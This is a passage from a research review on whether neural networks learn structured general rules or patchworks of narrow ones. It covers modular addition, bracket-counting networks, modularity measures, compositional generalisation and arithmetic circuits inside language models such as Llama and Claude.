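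The gradients are more informative about the shared body. With the strongest weight decay, the gradients for addition and multiplication had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for two batches of the same task, so the two tasks pushed the weights in partly similar directions. With half as much weight decay, the similarities between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. These results hint at some sharing under strong weight decay, but they don't identify a circuit that both tasks use.

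Xu reports that pruning small weights ruined the finished networks, as did replacing each layer's weights with a simpler approximation, or making all the weights 5% larger or smaller. During training, each network's weights had moved mainly along a few directions, and removing less than 10% of the gradient outside those directions prevented grokking. With much larger removals, two-task networks partly recovered, but three-task networks did not.

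The fragility shows that the solutions are spread across many weights. The algorithm may still be organised, since a network can distribute a tidy rotation over all its neurons. But the fragility suggests that a network that learns a general rule may not have parts that people can remove or adjust separately.

### Rules that training misses

Counting brackets is a harder test for training. A string such as "(())" is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A recurrent neural network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, can check this with a single ReLU neuron:

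$$h_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(U h+a) \quad\text{or}\quad h_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(U h+b),$$

where $a$ applies to an opening bracket and $b$ to a closing one. With $U=1$, $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the neuron keeps an exact count of the unmatched brackets, and the string is balanced if the count ends at zero.

In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained three kinds of recurrent network from random weights on strings of up to 50 brackets. Training found approximate counters, but not the exact one. The LSTMs, which use adjustable gates to control their memory, were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 brackets but made at least one mistake on every string of 1,000. Only one of the thirty networks tested, a ReLU network, got any of these long strings right, and it got 4% of them right.

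Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, shows which kind of rule a network tends to learn. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote several programs for the task and compiled them into transformer weights. One program moves along the string and flips a single bit at each one. Another counts all the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd. Once everything the training examples don't require is removed, the first program has 7 rules and works for strings of any length, while the second has 31 rules and fails on totals absent from those examples.

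Transformers trained on strings of up to 20 symbols behaved like the second program. They were correct on some longer strings but failed when there were more ones than in training. Shaw and colleagues conclude that, in this case, training favoured the program that needed the fewest layers over the one with the fewest rules, the bit-flipping program, which uses a layer for each step along the string. This is evidence for Freeborn's claim that patchworks are easier to discover, although it is based on the networks' answers, not their internals.

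### Starting from correct weights

In the doctoral thesis *What Really Counts* (2024), El-Naggar started a bracket-counting network at the correct weights and trained it further to test whether training stays at a well-structured solution. The network had one linear neuron and had to report whether a string contained more opening than closing brackets.

One version passed its output through a sigmoid, a smooth curve that approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, and used cross-entropy loss. The other cut off its output at exactly 0 and 1 and used squared error. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs on strings of 50 brackets, after 100 passes through the training data.

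| Starting weights | Output and loss | Trained on 2 brackets | Trained on 4 | Trained on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sigmoid, cross-entropy | 69.3% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Random | Sigmoid, cross-entropy | 69.0% | 89.3% | 92.7% |
| Correct | Cut-off, squared error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Cut-off, squared error | 61.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |

With the sigmoid, starting from the correct weights gave almost no advantage by the end of training. The correct weights had a loss of exactly zero with the cut-off output, so training never changed them.

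But training with the cut-off version did not return the network to the exact solution when its weights started slightly off. In a smaller set of runs, El-Naggar added random errors of up to 0.1 to the correct weights before training, and the trained networks got only 54% of the longer strings right. Rounding their weights to whole numbers restored perfect accuracy, so the networks were still close to the exact solution. Penalties on large weights made the results worse, reducing accuracy to about 50% even on the training data. The penalties were probably too strong for this task, so the result is weak evidence about mild weight decay.

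El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on the single-neuron ReLU counter in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*. With hand-set weights, the network was perfect on strings of 1,000 brackets. After 30 training passes through strings of up to 50 brackets, with squared error and a sigmoid output, it averaged only 1.2% of the long strings completely right and made its first mistake after about 905 brackets. Networks that started from random weights averaged 0.4% of strings completely right, with the first mistake after 846 brackets. However, only 12 of the 35 runs from random weights converged, while all ten from the correct weights did.

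Much of this loss may come from imprecise weights. If the recurrent weight $U$ falls from 1 to 0.9995, a bracket read 1,000 steps earlier contributes only 0.61 to the count instead of 1. The network then gives wrong answers on long strings, although it still counts with one neuron and the same simple rule.

The hand-set network also did not start at a minimum of the loss. When the count is zero, it outputs 0.38, which rounds to the right answer of 0 but still incurs a loss, so training could reduce the loss by changing the weights. Multiplying the output layer's weights by 100 would remove nearly all of the loss without changing the rounded answers. Training from those weights would better test whether the counting rule itself is stable.

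The same issue affects a test by Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM that perfectly recognises strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. They then measured the loss at nearby weight settings, without training the network further. With common penalties on large weights, some of these settings had a lower loss than the hand-built network but were less accurate on long strings. This is partly because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 to hold its gates fully open, and each one adds more than 16,000 to the sum of squared weights.

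Lan and colleagues then replaced the penalty with the number of bits needed to write down the weights. The perfect network now had the lowest loss of any network near it, because 127 takes few bits to write down. But this measure jumps as the weights change, so ordinary gradient descent can't use it.

Shaw and colleagues prove when the correct weights of a compiled transformer are stable under a loss that measures errors in the program's intermediate steps and adds a penalty on the weights. If the training examples require every rule and every condition in the program, any small change to a single weight increases the loss. Otherwise, at least one weight can be changed slightly without increasing the loss. For example, training examples with at most 20 ones don't require a rule for 21. The theorem doesn't rule out lowering the loss by changing several weights at once, and in ordinary training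 the loss is based only on the final answer.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that continues ordinary training from a compiled transformer. The best-known compiler, *Tracr* (2023), translates programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match the operations of a transformer. Researchers have mostly used Tracr's output for other purposes. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to imitate compiled algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes 86 programs turned into transformers that are more realistic than compiled ones. Training rewards each new network for responding to internal changes as the compiled one does, so the training objective itself favors the compiled structure.

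Tracr's networks would also be an unusual starting point because they keep every variable in a separate set of directions. *Tracr* warns that findings about compiled models may not carry over to real ones.

### How far arithmetic goes

Modular addition is a convenient test partly because one short rule gives every answer and, with a modulus of 113, researchers can check every possible input. Most of what a language model learns has exceptions and no complete list of cases, so learning a general rule may reduce the total weight the network needs by much less than it does in modular addition. Researchers also often choose strong weight decay and a small training set because these settings produce grokking within a reasonable time.

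Recognising the algorithm is also difficult. Researchers found the rotation circuit by guessing that a cyclic task might involve waves and then designing tests for them. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* uses an automated method that does not need such a guess, but tests it on a task whose answer was already known.

Finding the weight changes that form a network's features can require knowing which tasks the network is learning. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, looked for these changes in a transformer trained on four kinds of arithmetic. The main directions in which the weights moved affected the features less than random directions did. When Xu calculated a separate gradient for each task, the main directions of those gradients had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. Separating gradients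 by task would be much harder in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks it learns.

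## Whether modular tasks produce modular networks

Networks trained on tasks with known parts often use partly separate weights for those parts. They are less likely to reuse the same weights wherever a part is needed. In the clearest test, networks that had to do the same addition in two places learned it twice. With suitable training data, a network can still handle new combinations of familiar parts, even if no one can identify a module for each part.

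### Two measures on four neurons

One measure of modularity uses only the weights. Treat each connection between two neurons as a line whose strength is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, and divide the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the connection strengths at each of the group's neurons, so a connection inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses between groups.

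Suppose two input neurons carry the quantities $p$ and $q$, and each connects to its own output neuron with a weight of 1 and to the other output neuron with a weight of 0.1. If we group each input with its own output, the connections between the groups have a total weight of 0.2 and each group has a volume of 2.2, so the n-cut is $0.2/2.2+0.2/2.2\approx0.18$. If all four weights were 1, the n-cut would be $2/4+2/4=1$.

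Functional specialisation depends on what each part of the network does. To test for it, researchers freeze a trained network's weights and search for a mask that sets as many of them as possible to zero while the network can still do one of its tasks. They then ablate the weights the mask kept, setting them to zero and restoring the others. If the network can no longer do that task but can still do the rest, it has a separate part for that task.

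The two measures can give conflicting results. If $q$ is usually 100 times as large as $p$, the first output in the example, $p+0.1q$, is mostly $q$. The n-cut is still 0.18, but removing the neuron that carries $q$ ruins both outputs.

A network can also use separate weights for separate tasks without having a low n-cut. Suppose a network takes inputs $p$ and $q$ and outputs $p+q$ and $p-q$. All four weights have size 1, and no division of the neurons into two groups gives an n-cut below 1. Two of the weights compute the sum and the other two compute the difference, so removing either pair leaves the other output intact. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, mask individual weights for this reason. They compare neurons to wires, which different computations can share even if they use separate weights.

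### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained dense networks to recognise small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. They gradually pruned 90% of the weights and used a standard algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 groups. They also made 50 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the number and sizes of the weights, so any difference in n-cut between a network and its shuffled copies must come from how the weights are arranged.

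For digits, the trained networks had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for the shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the trained networks' n-cut to 8.35. The trained networks were reliably more modular than chance, but 70% to 74% of their connection strength crossed between groups. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

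Filan and colleagues also designed a task with two obvious parts. Each picture showed two digits side by side, and the network had to add them modulo 10. In a control task, both digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. The table compares these tasks with two others that used randomly labeled pictures of random dots.

| Task | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise one digit | 8.88 | 9.18 |
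| Name the digit shown twice | 8.92 | 9.04 |
| Add two different digits | 8.46 | 9.18 |
| Memorise 3,000 random pictures | 8.75 | 9.15 |
| Try to memorise 60,000 random pictures, without success | 9.34 | 9.33 |

The networks that added two digits were the most modular, as we would expect if they processed the two halves of the picture separately. The effect was less consistent with pictures of clothing, where the networks that added had a slightly higher n-cut than the control networks but differed more from their shuffled copies. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, no pruned network was more modular than all its shuffled copies on either version of the task.

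The networks that memorised random pictures were about as modular as the networks that recognised digits, even though random pictures have no parts to discover. Clusters in the weights may therefore be a by-product of fitting data, whether or not the solution is well structured.

Another experiment tested whether training preserves modularity present from the start. Before training, Filan and colleagues assigned the hidden neurons to ten random groups, strengthened the connections within each group and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the n-cut for digits was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy barely changed. Training kept much of this grouping in dense networks, but the effect was far weaker in convolutional ones. Because the groups were random, they had no particular relation to the parts of the task.

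### Separate jobs and repeated work

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses different weights for different jobs, and whether it reuses the same weights when it has to do one job in several places. For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. The weights for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had some tendency to separate different computations.

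They tested reuse by training networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A well-structured network could send both pairs through one adder. The dense networks received one pair at a time, so the networks could have used the same weights for both sums without interference. The table gives these networks' accuracy after masking.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
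|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |

The networks had learned two separate adders, much like the patchwork counting network. LSTMs separated the two sums even more cleanly. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is difficult because the weights that carry numbers to a common adder also tend to change how the network represents those numbers. The loss also didn't reward sharing, and the networks had enough weights for two adders. This is strong evidence that training can fail to reuse a component even when the repeated job is identical, at least in small networks with more weights than they need.

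Csordás and colleagues found a similar problem with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into a sequence of moves. They trained networks on every kind of command, then used only some of the combinations to search for masks. The masked networks did much worse on the remaining combinations, although the same rules applied. They conclude that the networks had learned weights specific to particular combinations. But the search also rewarded removing weights, so it may have removed parts of a general rule that the chosen commands didn't need.

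Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, found more evidence of separate parts. In one of their tasks, a network was given four pictures of two shapes each and had to choose the odd one out. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately or learn a single template for the combination. Lepori and colleagues searched for weights that detected one property, then tested those weights and the rest of the network separately on both properties.

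This test covered two image networks and a small language model, with 16 combinations of network, task and property. In all 16, the selected weights did significantly better on their own property than on the other, but in only eight combinations, removing those weights had a significantly different effect on the two properties. For example, one network had a small, separate part for detecting contact, but its ability to count shapes was spread more widely.

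Searching for a mask can also create a function that the trained network did not have, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the test on networks with random weights. For ResNet-50, an image network, three of the six results were no different from the random networks' results. The researchers had also chosen the search settings that gave the clearest separation, so their results are closer to a best case than an average one. Even so, the other results suggest that ordinary training can separate parts without weight decay or dropout, since the researchers used neither. Starting from a language model pretrained on general text made the separation more reliable, but similar pretraining did not help the image networks.

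These tests measure separation, but they do not show whether a network would reuse the same contact detector in another task. The networks in the double-addition experiment failed at that kind of reuse.

### Supplying the modules in advance

If ordinary networks rarely organise themselves fully, one response is to build the modules into the architecture and leave training to assign a job to each. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this by training about 20,000 models on artificial data. In the simplest version, each example contains two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that says which rule to apply. The right answer is

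$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2,$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each rule. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had exactly one module per rule.

Mittal and colleagues compared a single undivided network with three modular designs. The first modular design learned how much to use each module based on the whole input, and the second did so based on the rule label alone. In the third, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

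The networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. The networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat the undivided ones, but often only by a small margin. Some modules handled several rules while others were hardly used, a problem called collapse. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case by

$$1-R\min_m p(m),$$

where $R$ is the number of rules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work done by module $m$. With four equally common rules, this is 0 if every module does a quarter of the work and 1 if any module does nothing. Collapse and poor specialisation both became worse as the number of rules increased.

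A likely reason is that the network multiplies each module's output by how much it uses that module. This scales down the module's gradient by the same factor, so a module that the network uses little early on receives little further training. *On the specialization of neural modules* makes the related theoretical point that a modular architecture guarantees that modules can be combined, but not that each one specialises.

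In this experiment, gradient descent did not find the well-structured solution, with one rule per module, even though the modular networks could represent it and had unlimited fresh data. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, however, so better settings or an added penalty for unused modules might help. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that modular networks often perform better, but that how to use a task's modularity during training "remains elusive".

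### Goals that keep changing

The biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a condition that produces modular networks in simulated evolution. These simulations make random changes to a population of networks and keep the ones that best meet a goal, without using gradients. According to the summary of their results in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks usually ended up non-modular when the goal stayed constant. Even networks that started out modular quickly became less modular, because they gained connections that improved their performance.

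The result was different when the goal kept changing but always consisted of the same sub-goals. For example, a network might have to report whether two conditions both hold, and later whether at least one does. A network with a separate part for each condition needs to change only the step that combines them. Under such goals, networks evolved a module for each sub-goal and kept it. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of this process that is simple enough to solve mathematically. The model helps explain why modules appear and why evolution can be much faster than under a constant goal.

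Ordinary gradient descent lacks the indirect selection for useful variants that these simulations share with Picbreeder. When the goal changes, it could alter the weights inside the modules as well as those that combine them. If each batch of training data mixes all the goals, the network has to meet them all at once instead of switching between them.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a situation closer to this. Its simulated gene networks must produce new patterns of activity under some conditions and keep their old patterns under others. Modularity helps because a change that serves one pattern is less likely to spoil another, so modularity can evolve without the goal varying over time. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* supports this explanation. When the simulation started to require a second pattern,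 a normalised modularity score rose from an average of −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

Varying goals do not always increase modularity, even in evolution. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target kept alternating, but modularity did not increase under any of the settings tested, even when only half the genes were involved in the contest.

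### Scarce connections and scarce weights

Filan and colleagues pruned their networks partly because of another idea from evolution, Clune, Mouret and Lipson's 2013 argument that penalising connections can make networks modular. Filan and colleagues used gradient descent, with mixed results. In dense networks that recognised digits, pruning roughly doubled the difference in n-cut between trained networks and their shuffled copies, from 0.14 to 0.30. After pruning, small convolutional networks that recognised digits were less modular than their shuffled copies, but larger ones trained with dropout on colour photographs were more modular than theirs.

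A closer equivalent of a connection cost is L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. Its effect depended on the task. When each network computed 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as $x^2$ and $x^2y$, the L1 penalty lowered the n-cut after pruning from 8.01 to 6.67. For digit classification, it raised the n-cut from 8.88 to 10.06. Penalising connections may therefore help mainly when a task has parts worth sharing, though two tasks are weak evidence. Weight-sparse transformers are language models with a much stricter limit on connections.

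Csordás and colleagues have some evidence that a shortage of weights encourages reuse. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which rearranged the pixels in a different fixed order. The network could use the same later layers for every task if it learned a new first layer each time to undo the rearrangement. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used. Later tasks reused few of these frozen weights until the free ones ran out. The researchers could also increase reuse by starting the search for each new task's weights with a strong preference for those already in use, but that requires knowing in advance which tasks have something in common.

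### Which combinations the training data cover

The experiments with masks and clusters date from 2020 to 2023, and most used small networks. Several more recent studies instead test whether a network trained on some combinations of parts can handle the others, an ability called compositional generalisation.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary dense networks can generalize compositionally. They built each task by combining a few modules from a fixed list. Each module was a set of weights, and adding the chosen sets together gave the weights of a small target network. The trained network received an input and a description of the task, and had to match the target network's outputs. Choosing 3 modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, even before varying how much each module contributes.

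Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance on new combinations of modules. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, large enough networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers on unseen tasks. This held for six ways of describing the task, including written instructions and a few worked examples.

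The choice of training tasks also mattered. A network cannot learn a module that never appears in training. Earlier work by Schug and others, which Redhardt and colleagues build on, found that the training combinations must also be connected. Suppose modules A to D appear only with one another, and so do modules E to H. Different rules for combining the two groups then fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine the right answer for A with E. In the experiments, disconnected training sets and rarely used modules both made performance worse, but having a few especially common modules did not.

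Vision experiments also suggest that variety matters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately. They found that a wider range of combinations improved generalisation, while more data alone did not.

A network may need only a small part of that range if its training examples include the intermediate steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) used parity tasks in which a hidden set of 7 out of 15 positions determined the answer. A transformer trained on 122 such tasks, with the steps written out, could solve about 6,400 others. Shaw and colleagues' transformers were less successful at parity, although their tasks were different. The written steps help because they divide the problem into parts for the network.

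Examples can also fail to teach composition if models can solve them with a shortcut. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested this in language models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. After further training that included 100 two-step examples with no shortcut, the models solved 17%, 18% and 25% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts. With only one-step examples, or with randomly chosen two-step ones, they solved at most 2.2%. Replacing the shortcut-free examples with ones that had shortcuts gradually removed the benefit. Suitable examples were therefore necessary but far from sufficient, since even the best model failed on about three quarters of the problems.

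### Composition without visible modules

A network that handles new combinations must have learned a general rule, because separate rules for each training combination would not cover new ones. But the general rule does not have to occupy its own group of neurons or weights. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a dense network can approximate all their tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every combination would take exponentially more. They did not establish whether SGD is guaranteed to find the smaller solution, but their experiments suggest that it often finds something similar.

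They could also recover which modules a new task used, and how strongly, from only a weighted sum of the neurons' activity in the trained networks' third layer, with an accuracy ($R^2$) of 0.90 to 0.99. Networks that generalised poorly had lost some of this information, even when the task description stated it directly.

This explains how a network can combine parts without having a visible module for each. In the earlier network that mixed $p$ and $q$ in both neurons, a weighted sum of the two neurons' activations also recovers each quantity. Redhardt and colleagues show that their networks represent the parts of each task. They did not test for clusters or search for masks, so their results don't show whether the networks also have a separate circuit for each part.

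Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives a mathematical account of composition without modules. The model places each entity $a$ at a position $\mathbf{x}_a$ in 16 dimensions and represents each relation as a movement. Learning that $a$ has relation $r$ to $b$ means making $\mathbf{x}_a+\mathbf{r}$ equal to $\mathbf{x}_b$. If relation $z$ always has the same effect as $x$ followed by $y$, the model has learned the composition when

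$$\mathbf{r}_z=\mathbf{r}_x+\mathbf{r}_y.$$

No dimension has to represent a particular relation, because rotating all the positions and movements together would leave every distance, and therefore every answer, unchanged.

In the simplest version of the model, the remaining error in this equation at time $t$ is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates:

$$\delta(t)=\sum_k a_k\,\zeta_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t/\tau}.$$

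Each $k$ is a pattern of positions and movements. $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that pattern, $a_k$ is how much the composition depends on it, $\zeta_k(0)$ is its initial error, and $\tau$ sets the overall pace of training. Compositions that depend on strongly constrained patterns appear early. If a composition depends on a pattern that the facts do not constrain at all, further training on the same facts cannot determine the answer. Disconnected tasks caused problems in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments for the same reason.

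Rydel tested this by training networks on two groups of entities with no facts connecting them. The networks learned the layout of each group but not where the groups lay in relation to each other, and they correctly answered at most about one of 80 questions involving both groups. After Rydel added a single connecting fact to the training data, networks of one, two and three layers eventually answered an average of 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 questions correctly. Without the extra fact, they still answered fewer than one. In 468 of 600 runs, adding the fact also caused the network to get at least one of its original facts wrong, though all but one of these runs later recovered.

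The networks in this theory are linear, and reuse is built in because every fact about a relation uses the same movement. The theory predicts when a network that shares its relations will be able to combine them, but not whether an ordinary network would learn to share them rather than learn a separate copy for each context.

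## What the insides of language models show

Language models contain both narrow, specialized parts and shared ones. They do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, and they seem to retrieve the same fact in different ways depending on the type of question. But small transformers trained on artificial data represent independent quantities separately without being specifically trained to, and larger models reuse some intermediate results across different problems. Studies that follow models through training have found little sign of well-structured solutions breaking down. In arithmetic, for example, the narrow rules were already present when the model first became good at it.

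### Subtracting with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226-68=". The models read each number as a single token, or unit of text. To find the components that matter, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21+17=", and measured how much the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights, the components they found accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance.

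A few attention heads first copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where the answer will go. In the second half of the network, individual neurons then raise the scores of particular answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to do this for one operation.

One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Other neurons could narrow these to 158. Suppose one raises the scores of even numbers, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165. Then 158 gets support from all four neurons, 148 and 168 from three, and 157 from only two. Without the neuron for numbers ending in 8, the eight even numbers from 150 to 164 would tie for the most support.

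Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this sort, based on a pattern they could describe, such as an even first number or an answer within some range. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually affected other sums less. The model could still answer many of the affected sums because other rules also supported the right answer. With no neurons switched off, the relevant neurons gave the right answer less total support on sums the model got wrong than on sums it got right. A shortage of rules didn't cause these mistakes, since the sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons.

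This is a patchwork, but a less extreme one than the counting network with a separate adder for each category. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions, and more than half of the important neurons for each operation also matter for at least one other. Networks that learn modular addition also combine partial clues, since each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates. But the clues in those networks fit together for every pair of numbers, whereas Llama's rules leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues note that they could only find patterns they thought to look for, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

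Kumar and colleagues cite a similar mixture in Anthropic's Claude. When Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude added 36 and 59, part of the calculation was a rough rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 comes to around 92. A parallel path computed the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path is a complete method of addition, but combining them is not obviously worse than carrying digits as people do on paper.

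### Local rules for a board game

Othello is a board game in which players capture a line of their opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of legal moves. It learned to keep track of the board from the moves alone. A later study found that it did this with a large collection of local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 all count as "theirs".

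This rule ignores who owned the discs before the move, so it will sometimes be wrong, and it doesn't work for the next row. A single general rule would cover every row and direction. But a transformer that reads moves as text has no built-in way to apply the same weights to every square, so some of the repetition may come from the architecture rather than gradient descent.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that networks' models of the world were often incoherent, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that collections of narrow rules may explain why. There may be no possible world in which all of a network's answers are true. For example, if a network's driving directions put the station one block north of the museum on one route and two blocks north on another, no map could fit both, even though either answer could seem correct on its own.

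### What prompts can reveal

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether models could perform the same operation in different settings. In April 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a sequence. It succeeded in all three trials with numbers but failed in all three with the words of a sentence. They take this as a hint that the model did not apply the same procedure to both.

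The mistakes point to a different explanation. In two of the three failures, the model replaced the right four words. Its only error was also changing "am" to "are" after replacing "I" with "You" or "We". The model seems to have a working replacement procedure, which its tendency to write grammatical sentences interfered with. Kumar and colleagues would call this entanglement, which they also suspect here, but it is weak evidence of fracture.

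In another test, ChatGPT's image generator succeeded every time at drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb, but never at drawing an ape's hand with one. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it had separate procedures for the two. Or it may have had one procedure that failed on apes because the model drew their hands badly even without the extra thumb.

As with GPT-3's trouble counting geese, a wrong answer doesn't show whether a model uses one procedure or several, and neither does a later model's right answer. Sheppard and colleagues add that tasks that exposed a weakness tend to be included in the next models' training, so passing them is less informative. They still see signs of fracture in newer models, and cite a finding that GPT-5's instruction-following performance fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning.

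### One fact, several routes

Experiments on a model's internals can distinguish between some of these explanations. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether language models store each fact once. A database would use the same entry for the capital of France to answer an open question, fill in a blank or check whether a statement is true. Elhelo and colleagues searched four models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, for small sets of neurons and attention heads that the model needed for one fact in one type of question. A set qualified only if switching it off spoiled that answer but left the model able to use the same fact in other types of question, and other facts in the same type.

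Such sets turned up in all four models. In tests on countries' official languages, switching off a set in one of the smaller models lowered accuracy on that set's own fact and question type by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other question types, and on other facts, fell by at most 8%.

A search through so many components might find a set that merely disrupts one answer, so Elhelo and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They replaced the country's name with placeholder text, then copied in the activity that the chosen components had on the original question. This restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy, which suggests the components carry information about the fact itself.

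The routes can also compensate for one another. In tests on the locations of landmarks, switching off a set reduced one model's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Switching off the set for a different question type instead reduced accuracy by at most 8% without written reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it. Writing out the reasoning therefore seems to draw on several routes at once, so an attempt to delete a fact from a model may fail if it targets only one type of question.

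These results are stronger evidence of fracture than the prompt tests. They show that the routes have some separate parts, but they don't show that each route has a complete copy of the fact. Elhelo and colleagues designed their search to leave other question types unaffected, so it would have avoided any components that all the routes share.

### Parts that models share

Other experiments looked for shared parts directly. To name the capital of the country that contains a landmark, a model can first work out the country, an intermediate answer that researchers call the bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that moved the internal representation of a bridge from one type of problem to another. The moved representation still influenced the answer, and its influence grew with more worked examples in the prompt. The mechanism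 was clear in a model with 27 billion weights but weak and noisy in one with 2 billion, which gives some support to the hope that larger models are better organised.

Language models may also reuse the parts that do arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites Feucht and colleagues (2026), who report that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle, as the days of the week do. If the same circuit adds numbers and counts forward through the week, the model is reusing one circuit where it could have learned two.

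The evidence on whether models share knowledge of facts across languages is mixed. Elhelo and colleagues cite one study in which models developed either shared or separate representations of a fact in different languages. Another study found that how well a model recalled a fact in a given language depended mostly on how often the fact appeared in training, rather than on transfer from other languages.

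Sheppard and colleagues point to further signs of order. In several language models, the activity for related ideas, such as the numbers in a count, the days of the week or colours, forms simple, regular shapes. They also cite Cammarata (2026) as suggesting that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. But they argue that describing a representation doesn't show whether it is a good one. The arithmetic rules, for example, are each easy to describe but together are still a patchwork.

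We can't yet say how much of a language model is orderly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that explanations of circuits typically cover only a narrow subset of abilities, prompts or neurons. Researchers may also be more likely to find and publish circuits that make sense to them.

### Five hidden processes

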